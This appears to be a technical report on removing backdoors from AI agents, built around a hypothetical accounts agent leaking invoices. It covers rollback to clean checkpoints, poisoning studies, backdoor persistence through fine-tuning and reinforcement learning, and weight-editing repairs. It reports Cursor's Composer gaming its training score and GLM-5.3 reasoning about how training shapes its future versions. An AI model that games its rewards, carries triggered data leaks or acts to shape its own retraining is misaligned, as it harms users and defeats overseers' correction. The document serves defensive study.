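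The clearest exception is the coding-tool company Cursor. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, it described training its Composer model by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real use, adjusts the weights and tests the result. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a problem that went unnoticed for 28 days, as the invoice leak did, could affect up to 134 releases.

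Composer has already learned unwanted behavior this way without any attacker. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the scoring in both cases.

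It is unknown whether a malicious user could do the same on purpose. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to make progress, which should limit any one person's influence. However, Hillel and colleagues found that dilution gave little protection in their much smaller tests. Cursor checks each version for significant regressions before release. That should catch a model that has become worse at coding, but it might miss a subverted one, since the students in *Malice in Agentland* got better at their tasks as they learned to leak.

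## Restoring an earlier version of the weights

After the November training run, the leak is in the weights, and clearing sessions, notes and startup files no longer stops it. The company can reload the weights it was using before the run. No other repair to the weights removes a change exactly. Each round of training takes the current weights θₖ and a set of records Dₖ and computes new weights θₖ₊₁ = T(θₖ, Dₖ). If Dⱼ is the first set that contains planted examples, the checkpoint θⱼ was trained only on earlier records, so the attack can't have affected it. The company doesn't need to know the trigger or how the model stores the backdoor, but it must have kept θⱼ and be able to tell which checkpoint that is.

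Both are easy in the November case, because only one run used the leaking transcripts. The company restores the weights from before November 23, confirms it has the right file, and repeats the run without the 1,435 transcripts it should have quarantined. The job is harder when a model has been through many rounds of training and nobody knows which one introduced the backdoor.

### Finding the first bad checkpoint

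Suppose the model has had 64 rounds of training, with a checkpoint saved after each, and the latest version leaks any invoice that mentions both "freight" and "surcharge". The company knows the trigger, so it can test any checkpoint on such invoices. If the backdoor stays once the model has learned it, testing the middle checkpoint each time halves the number of rounds that could have introduced it. Since 2⁶ = 64, six tests are enough to find the round. The results below are invented.

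| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Possible first bad checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Leaks | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 41 to 48 |
| 4 | 44 | Leaks | 41 to 44 |
| 5 | 42 | Clean | 43 or 44 |
| 6 | 43 | Clean | 44 |

The company would restore checkpoint 43 and examine the data from round 44. Each test needs many runs, because a newly learned backdoor may work only occasionally. If a checkpoint leaks one triggered invoice in ten, the chance that 50 runs all look clean is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

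If the company doesn't know the trigger, it has nothing to test for, so every checkpoint passes, including the ones with the backdoor. The company would test numbers 32, 48, 56, 60, 62 and 63, find no backdoor in any of them, and restore 63, even though the backdoor may have been in the weights since the first round.

The date then has to come from records. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends logging every filter and change applied to training data, and the source and date of each document. For text written by a model, the log should also name the model. If a source turns out to be bad, the company can look up the first training round that used it. US NSA guidance also recommends tracking where data came from and signing trusted revisions. If the records don't settle the date, the safest choice is a checkpoint from before the model read any untrusted data.

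Even when the trigger is known, the search can lead to the wrong stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the pretraining data but did not poison any later stage. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text. The planted documents taught the model to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained a certain company's name.

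The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, rarely produced the command after pretraining. It produced the command for 92.0 percent of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning and for 92.7 percent at the end of training. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

After searching those checkpoints, the company would conclude that the fine-tuning introduced the backdoor. If it then restored the pretrained model and repeated the same clean fine-tuning, the backdoor would come back. It would be better to fine-tune a copy of each candidate checkpoint before testing it, though six tests would then require up to six extra training runs.

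### Checking that the file is the right one

The company also has to confirm that nobody has altered the checkpoint since it was saved. It can compare the checkpoint's hash with a recorded one, but someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature makes that harder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher's software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the list. NVIDIA signs every model version it hosts in its NGC catalog this way.

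A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the model was clean to begin with, so checkpoint 44 could have a valid signature.

A dishonest employee might also sign a bad model in the company's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a safeguard in which the training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signature, so the company can spot any it didn't authorize.

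Signatures are most useful against what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. The company's own training history is still clean, so it can restore its latest signed checkpoint without losing any training. To catch a swap, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the models in service with reference hashes and requiring several people to approve each deployment. The comparison doesn't work during training because the weights, and therefore their hash, keep changing.

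The software that runs the model can also change while the weights file stays the same. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool that records the versions of selected software packages alongside the model's hash and checks both before loading the model. A company restoring an old checkpoint should compare its current software with that record, because a fault in an updated package could otherwise look like a failed rollback.

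### Repeating the later training

Checkpoint 43 lacks everything the model learned in rounds 44 to 64, good and bad. To recover the good part, the company has to repeat those 21 rounds without the planted data.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that makes this repetition exact. During the original training, the system logs the order of the examples, the random-number seeds and the size of each adjustment. To remove some records, it restores a checkpoint from before their first use and replays the log, replacing those records with blanks that don't affect the weights. For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without those records.

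The match depended on leaving blanks where the deleted records had been. When X closed the gaps instead, the batches changed, and so did the final weights. A company that retrains on a cleaned dataset in the usual way therefore gets a new model rather than the old one without its backdoor, and should test it as a new model.

The checkpoint also has to include the optimizer state, the running averages of past adjustments that the training software uses to calculate new ones. If the company restored the old weights but kept the current averages, the poisoned rounds could still influence the repeated training.

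X's method needs logs from the original run, so it can't help with a model trained without them. X also tested it only on single processors, while developers train large models on thousands. The logs for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took up only about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Storing 64 checkpoints of that size would take about 710 gigabytes.

The amount of training to repeat depends on when the model read the first bad record. If *m* bad records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the expected share is about

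m / (m + 1)

If bad records are scattered at random through the training data, rolling back to before the first one means repeating, on average, half the run for one bad record, 95 percent for 20, and 99.6 percent for 250. In X's largest test, removing 1,013 of 20,256 records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original training. Rollback therefore saves the most work when the bad records appear together late in training.

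### When there is no clean checkpoint

If poison is scattered through the original training data, there may be no clean earlier version of the weights to restore. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger was followed by gibberish.

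They then added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack with 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter model. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smaller one.

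Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Suppose a pretraining run has 64 evenly spaced checkpoints and 250 poisoned documents scattered at random. Each interval between checkpoints then contains about four poisoned documents on average, and the chance that none come before the first checkpoint is (63/64)²⁵⁰, or about 2 percent. The only clean version is therefore almost certainly the untrained model.

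The early checkpoints could pass a test with the trigger. By checkpoint 25 the model would have been trained on about 98 of the documents, and 100 were too few to install the backdoor in the experiments. But if the company restored that checkpoint and continued training on the same data, the model would see the other 152 or so and probably learn the backdoor again.

The company therefore has to clean the data before repeating the run. If it knows the trigger, it can search the data for it. A general filter would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens to succeed against a filter that catches 99.9 percent of them. Those tokens would make up only 0.0003 percent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

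These calculations assume that 250 documents are enough, which may not hold for behavior more complex than gibberish. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to get their 92.7 percent. In single runs with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the success rate was 20 percent with about 500,000 documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. An attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

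Banerjee and Aarne cite one case outside the laboratory. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that text let users bypass the model's safety rules.

### Copies that a rollback misses

Restoring the main model doesn't change any other models the company made from the bad version. Matsuoka lists adapters, merged models (which blend the weights of several models) and compressed models among the possible carriers. An adapter is usually a separate file, so loading it on top of the restored weights can bring the leak back. The company should discard everything it made from the bad version and remake it from the restored checkpoint.

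Compressed versions also need their own tests. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware, and the rounding can expose behavior that the full version never shows. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor meant to stay hidden until someone merged the model with another. At full precision, its attack success rate was zero. After compression to 8 bits per weight, the unwanted behavior appeared in 91.7 percent of tests with the trigger and 72.5 percent without it. The high rate without the trigger suggests that compression also weakened the model's safety training in general.

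In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), which tested models of about a billion parameters, some backdoors survived a switch to another compression method and others almost disappeared. If the accounts agent runs on a compressed model, the company should therefore compress each of the 64 checkpoints in the same way before testing it, because otherwise they could all pass even if some contain a backdoor.

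A student model trained on the bad version's outputs (distillation) can pick up the backdoor too. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly failed to transfer to the student, but ones designed to survive distillation did transfer. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines whether the student's backdoor responds to a broader or narrower set of inputs than the original. If it does, testing the student with only the known trigger may not be enough.

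The training text may look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne warn of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait, provided both models come from the same base model. The company should therefore quarantine everything the bad version wrote for training, including text unrelated to invoices.

Hashes can't identify these offshoots, because any change to the weights produces a different hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes comparing patterns in the weights to judge whether one model descends from another. That could identify a fine-tuned copy, but probably not a student that learned from the bad model's outputs without inheriting its weights. To find those students, the company needs records of which model wrote which data.

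### Who can roll back, and what it costs

Only someone who holds the weights can replace them. A customer of a hosted model can ask the provider to restore an earlier version, or switch to one if the provider still offers it, but can't verify which version is then running. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a particular model version.

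A company that downloaded an open model can return to the publisher's release and repeat its own fine-tuning. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, the company would need the publisher's earlier checkpoints, which may not be public. Those of the Pythia research models are, and Souly and colleagues used them for some of their experiments.

Repeating a small fine-tuning run takes little compute. X replayed one on a model of more than a billion parameters in under half an hour. Repeating pretraining takes far more. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train. If that run had 64 evenly spaced checkpoints, returning to number 43 would mean repeating about 560,000 of those hours. Until the new run finished, the developer would have to offer users a less capable model or take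 the service down. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the current weights and try to train the backdoor out of them.

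## Retraining on clean data

If the company kept no clean checkpoint, it can't roll back the model. It can instead fine-tune the suspect model on several thousand correctly handled invoices, hoping that the good examples will displace the bad behavior. In published tests, this usually makes a backdoor less reliable and occasionally nearly removes it, but some backdoors have kept working more than 90 percent of the time. The result depends largely on whether the clean examples activate the part of the model that produces the leak.

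### What one clean example does to a backdoor

If the trigger is a string of symbols that none of the clean invoices contain, fine-tuning never pairs it with a correct response. Fine-tuning can still make the leak less likely, but only as a side effect of changing weights that help produce both the leak and the ordinary work.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate this side effect for a single training step. In the terms of the invoice example, the backdoor's loss is

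L_b(θ) = −log p(leak | invoice with trigger, θ)

A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Its gradient, g_b, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Let g_c be the same kind of list for the loss on the clean examples. Training lowers the clean loss by moving the weights a small distance against g_c, and η sets the size of the step:

θ′ = θ − ηg_c

For a small step, the backdoor's loss changes by roughly g_b times the change in the weights, so

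L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) + g_b · (θ′ − θ) = L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

The last term contains a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The sign of the dot product determines whether the clean example weakens the backdoor.

Suppose a model has two weights and leaks 90 percent of invoices containing the trigger. Its backdoor loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Let g_b be (2, 0) and η be 0.01.

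| Clean gradient g_c | Dot product | Backdoor's loss after one step | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.105 | 90.0% |
| (−1, 3) | −2 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 0.085 | 91.8% |

When the dot product is zero, the clean work depends only on the second weight and the backdoor only on the first. If that stayed true throughout training, training on a million clean invoices would improve the agent's work without changing the leak rate. When the dot product is negative, each step weakens the backdoor a little, and 100 identical steps would cut the leak rate to about 12 percent. A positive dot product means that clean training strengthens the backdoor.

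In practice, the steps differ because both gradients change as the weights move. The gradient g_c shrinks as the model learns the clean examples. Once the model has little left to learn from them, retraining nearly stops eroding the backdoor, even if much of it remains.

### Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Developers often build an agent by taking another company's model and training it further. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in the original model would survive this further training. In each of three Qwen coding models, they planted a backdoor that made the agent upload a file of credentials to an outside address when the code it was reading contained a particular comment.

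They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. The supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 recordings of agents fixing software. The reinforcement learning used 1,600 other tasks, with full reward for solving the problem and partial reward for a fix that resembled the correct one. Neither stage included the trigger. The researchers also made a more persistent version of each backdoor to see how much worse the outcome could be. The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured on 100 unfinished jobs with the trigger at a random point.

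| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Persistent version, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning stopped the ordinary backdoor from working in most of the cases where it had succeeded, and subsequent reinforcement learning changed each figure by at most two test cases. The persistent backdoor was much harder to remove, and the agent carrying it solved at least as many software problems after training as the agent with the ordinary one.

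A rate of 7 or 20 percent is still dangerous if the attacker can try again. Suppose 20 percent of invoices containing the trigger cause the accounts agent to leak data, and the supplier sends ten different ones. If each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. With a 7 percent rate the chance is 52 percent, and with a 2 percent rate it is 18 percent.

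The remaining rate also depends on where the trigger appears. After fine-tuning, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked in 20 percent of cases when Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at random points in each job, but in only 2 percent when they placed it at the earliest possible point. A developer who tested only early triggers would have thought the backdoor was almost gone. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the same model's rates after fine-tuning were 51 percent for early triggers and about 40 percent for random ones, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what another developer's training would achieve.

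The result for the largest model calls for extra caution because planting the backdoor cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and the later training did not restore its ability. Few developers would have deployed a model this damaged.

### Why reinforcement learning left the backdoor alone

The training tasks contained no trigger, so nothing prompted the agent to leak during its attempts, and the scorer had no leaks to penalize. Boisvert and colleagues found the same pattern on τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, but it still leaked in 99.6 percent of tests with the trigger, compared with 99.7 percent before training.

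Neither experiment shows that reinforcement learning is inherently weaker against backdoors than fine-tuning. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps, while reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps with a step size 100 times smaller. The number of steps multiplied by the step size, a crude measure of how far the weights could move, was therefore 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning. That difference is large enough to explain much of the result.

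Reinforcement learning sometimes appeared to strengthen the backdoor. With early triggers, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 percent, a difference of six test cases that could easily be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51 to 70 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases or whether they would recur. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model and then applies reinforcement learning should therefore repeat its backdoor tests after the second stage.

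### How much more training helps

Zhan and colleagues also kept fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 steps on the same recordings lowered the attack success rate only from 20 to 17 percent. From that point, 800 more steps on those recordings left the rate at 16 percent, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 recordings the model had not seen before instead lowered it to 2 percent.

This is what the formula would predict if the model had little left to learn from the original recordings. But the new recordings also differed in that they showed agents failing to solve their tasks, and the researchers didn't establish that the model was still useful after learning from them. A company with a fixed set of clean invoices should at least expect diminishing returns from training on it again.

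Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. They also found that backdoors with almost perfect initial success rates faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. In one comparison, the backdoor that weakened faster at first was later the stronger one.

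Fine-tuning on a much larger scale was more effective. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The accounts agent handles 35 jobs a day, so producing that many records would take almost eight years.

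### Why inherited backdoors fare so differently

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "persistence" to mean how well a poisoning attack keeps working after clean fine-tuning, a defense or a change of task. They note that the field has few standard measures, which makes results hard to compare. Three further sets of experiments show how widely persistence varies.

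Boisvert and colleagues retrained agents that already leaked user data in response to a trigger. For τ-Bench, they fine-tuned the agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, only 70 of which came from the airline tasks used in the test. For WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they used the dataset that had installed the backdoor, with the poisoned records removed.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models had learned to label sentences as positive or negative, but to refuse to answer if certain rare words appeared. The clean training used more sentences of the same kind.

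In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) experimented with a backdoored model that revealed its system prompt when the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

| Experiment | Clean training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Up to 5,000 examples, mostly of other tool use | Above 90% |
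| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | The original data without the poisoned records | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, ordinary trigger | More of the task that carried the backdoor | 70%, 0% and 4% in three models |
| Cui and colleagues, persistent version | The same | 100% in all three models |
| Wen and colleagues | An unrelated task | About 40% |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers count. Zhan and colleagues scored a single response to each triggered job. Boisvert and colleagues scored whole tasks, in which an agent may see the trigger on many pages and one leak is enough to count. If an agent leaks in 20 percent of its encounters with the trigger, and each task contains ten independent encounters, it will leak in 89 percent of tasks. The rate per task can therefore stay high even after training has weakened the backdoor considerably. The most useful count for an operator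 is the one that matches the harm, which for the accounts agent is probably the number of invoices leaked.

The backdoor's initial strength also matters, and the attack success rate may not reveal it. A model that leaks with a probability of 99.9 percent and one that leaks with a probability of 99.9999 percent would both usually leak in all 100 of 100 tests. But the second model's backdoor loss is 1,000 times smaller, so retraining has to raise it further. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in initial backdoor strength. After the same fine-tuning, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23 percent and the strongest kept up to 95 percent. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 46 percent to zero in one model, from 87 to 4 percent in another, and from 100 to only 70 percent in a third. Because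 the models were different, initial strength may not be the only reason.

The measured gradients partly support the formula. Before fine-tuning, the dot product was negative in all three of Zhan and colleagues' models with the ordinary backdoor. Adjusted for the size of g_b, it was closest to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model, which kept the highest attack success rate. Across their variants, a more positive value generally went with a higher success rate after training.

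Cui and colleagues' figures fit the formula less well. They measured how closely the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The persistent backdoor scored 0.60 and survived intact, as the formula would suggest. The ordinary one scored 0.20, which is also positive, but its success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent. The researchers measured the gradients only in the model's final layer and at only one moment, so the formula may still hold for each update. But it describes a single update and can't predict the result of thousands.

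### Which clean examples reach the backdoor

The kind of clean training can matter more than the amount. Souly and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German in response to a trigger on German questions with English answers. These examples did not need to contain the trigger, but they all involved the choice of language that the backdoor controlled. As few as 50 to 100 examples weakened the backdoor significantly, and with at least 100 the attack success rate fell below 30 percent. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero in the Pythia model.

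For the accounts agent, the equivalent would be invoices that ask for a copy to be sent to an outside address, paired with responses in which the agent declines. The company can write such examples only if it knows what the backdoor does, and training on them is close to targeting the backdoor directly. Ordinary invoices don't mention an outside address, so they train the agent much less on whether to send a copy to one.

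Clean data may also contain the trigger by chance. If the trigger is the pair of words "freight" and "surcharge", some ordinary invoices will include both, and each one handled correctly trains the model not to leak when the trigger is present. A rare string of symbols is unlikely to appear in clean data. Even with a common trigger, a modest number of counterexamples may not be enough. Wen and colleagues mixed 100 clean examples of the triggering length into the data that installed their backdoor. The attack still succeeded 78 percent of the time when the trigger was one exact length, and 95 percent of the time when it was any length above a threshold.

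Preserving a model's existing skills during retraining can also preserve a backdoor. Developers who train a model on a new task often mix in examples of an old one so that the model doesn't forget it, a technique called replay. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the persistent backdoor on mathematics and programming. Without replay, its accuracy on the original sentence task fell to 81 percent and the attack success rate fell to 67 percent. When they included clean examples of the sentence task, accuracy was 88 percent and the attack success rate was 100 percent. The company would normally want the agent to keep its bookkeeping skills through retraining, but a backdoor closely tied to those skills may survive with them.

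It is unclear how well these results apply to the largest models. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings as inconclusive. However, according to later papers, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors survived standard safety training, and did so more often in larger models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defenses under the same conditions and found that attack success varied greatly between models and didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

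### Backdoors that become harder to find

Retraining that only partly removes a backdoor can make it harder for the company to find. When Souly and colleagues first planted the language-switching backdoor in a Pythia model, the model sometimes also responded to strings that resembled the trigger. Continued clean training quickly removed those responses, while the true trigger lost its effect only slowly. Someone guessing at possible triggers would therefore have had a better chance of finding the backdoor before the retraining.

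A backdoor can also partly recover. Cui and colleagues tested another kind of trigger in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and clean training on the original task cut its success rate from 100 to 4 percent. Further training on mathematics and programming, with clean sentences mixed in and no poisoned data, raised it to 17 percent. A low rate right after retraining therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate after the next routine update, so the company should keep the model on record as suspect.

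### Misbehavior on ordinary inputs

Retraining works much better when the unwanted behavior appears without a trigger. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which further training changes a model's behavior across a broad range of inputs. When a model has drifted, ordinary clean examples cover the inputs on which it misbehaves, so training on good answers directly makes the bad ones less likely.

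The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model misaligned by training on vulnerable code on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, whether the answers concerned code or a different subject. The paper warns that other kinds of misbehavior may be harder to remove. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), two later studies, by Soligo and colleagues and by Kaczér and colleagues, also found quick ways to realign such models.

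The November training could have taught the accounts agent to leak invoices in general, or only when a rare trigger appears. If the leak is general, every correctly handled invoice is a counterexample, and a modest amount of retraining may well work. The company can also easily observe the leak and measure whether retraining has fixed it. If the leak depends on a trigger, the same invoices may barely affect it, and the agent may look equally well behaved before and after retraining.

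Retraining can also turn broad misalignment into misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of misaligned answers to the standard test questions fell to 0.1 percent, and the model scored about the same as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But misaligned answers reappeared when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the setting of the harmful training. More clean training made these answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. The researchers got consistent results with a second set of clean data.

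Nobody had designed that coding prompt as a trigger. The clean examples corrected the model's behavior in the situations they covered but had less effect in the setting where it had learned to misbehave. So if the company retrains the accounts agent on general office conversations, it should test the agent on invoices, with its usual startup instructions in place, before concluding that the leak is gone.

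Developers who save checkpoints during fine-tuning can sometimes return to a slightly earlier one instead of retraining, and still keep the new skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In one example, a model became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but the checkpoint from step 8 had already learned the task and still behaved well.

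Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can weaken the safety training of a model that had none of these problems. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, versions of GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. A company that retrains the accounts agent to remove a leak should also check that the agent still refuses requests it refused before.

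### Models that reason about their own training

Retraining by reinforcement learning has another complication, because it trains the model on its own attempts. If a model behaved well during training to avoid being changed, there would be nothing to correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are fixed in advance, so the model cannot avoid correction this way.

In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later versions. The model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo Research warned that similar reasoning could preserve harmful ones. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also describes models whose current behavior sometimes takes future checkpoints into account. OpenAI observed that, late in reinforcement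 learning for capabilities, a model's reasoning could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

The GLM-5.3 report is not evidence that the model has a backdoor or can resist retraining. Written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's behavior, and a model can consider the effects of training without changing them. Training may also leave a backdoor in place when the clean examples never trigger it, even if the model makes no attempt to protect it.

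## Targeted removal and how it fails

Training on ordinary clean examples weakens a backdoor only when it happens to change weights that the backdoor uses. Targeted removal deliberately targets those weights, so it needs neither an old checkpoint nor years of clean invoices. The best published methods have cut attack success rates from nearly 100 percent to 5 percent or less, but those results depend on knowing the trigger, and suppressing one trigger can leave others working.

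### When the company knows the trigger and the behavior

Suppose an investigator finds that the accounts agent leaks invoices that mention both "freight" and "surcharge". The simplest repair is to write invoices containing both words, pair each with correct handling, and fine-tune the model on them. Each example then triggers the leaking behavior and trains the model against it.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson compared this repair with several others in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). They gave two small models six backdoors, one per copy of the model. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to answer, or insert a secret key into code it was writing. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

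| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with correct answers | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE (an edit to the weights) | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 |

The averages of about 29 percent combine very different results. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts cut the insults and refusals to 1 percent or less, but the secret key still appeared in 84 to 92 percent of tests, probably because the training prompts were general instructions and the secret-key backdoor worked only on coding requests. The company should therefore put the trigger words into realistic invoices, since office questions that contain them may not set off the leak.

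NEEDLE involves no training. It relies on the model's activations, the internal signals that pass from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues average the activations over responses to triggered prompts, do the same for ordinary prompts, and take the difference. After some adjustment, this gives a direction *b* of length 1 that represents the effect of the trigger. If *W* is a matrix of weights that writes into those signals, the simplest edit is

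W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

After the edit, bᵀW′ is zero, so the matrix can't write anything in the backdoor's direction. If *b* pointed along the first of two signals, a layer that used to write (3, 4) would now write (0, 4).

But other behavior may use the same direction. In one of the insult tests on Gemma, this simple edit also damaged the model's ability to refuse, and its rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE adjusts the edit to preserve four directions associated with refusing, which reduced the rise to 6 points. The overlap also explains why the method did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, where up to 15.5 percent of triggered prompts still worked on Qwen. In the secret key test, the closest to the invoice leak, that rate fell to zero in both models.

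Knowing the trigger also helps remove backdoors from language models that write by filling in masked words. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered the trigger, then used it to guide further training on 512 clean prompts, with the model's own outputs in place of correct answers. The attack's average success rate fell from 95 to 1 percent.

### Why punishing the bad answer can move the backdoor

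Another approach, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on poisoned examples. This trains the model away from the unwanted answer without giving it a correct one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can merely redirect the trigger to another wrong answer.

Suppose a model sorts invoices into "approve", "query" and "reject", and a trigger makes it approve an invoice it should reject. The model gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the score for "approve" in proportion to 1 − p(approve) and raises each other label's score in proportion to that label's current probability, so the second most likely label gains the most. The table shows one large step, with invented numbers.

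| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90% | 22% |
| Query | 8% | 72% |
| Reject (correct) | 2% | 5% |

A test that counted only wrongful approvals would show a great improvement, but the trigger still controls the answer.

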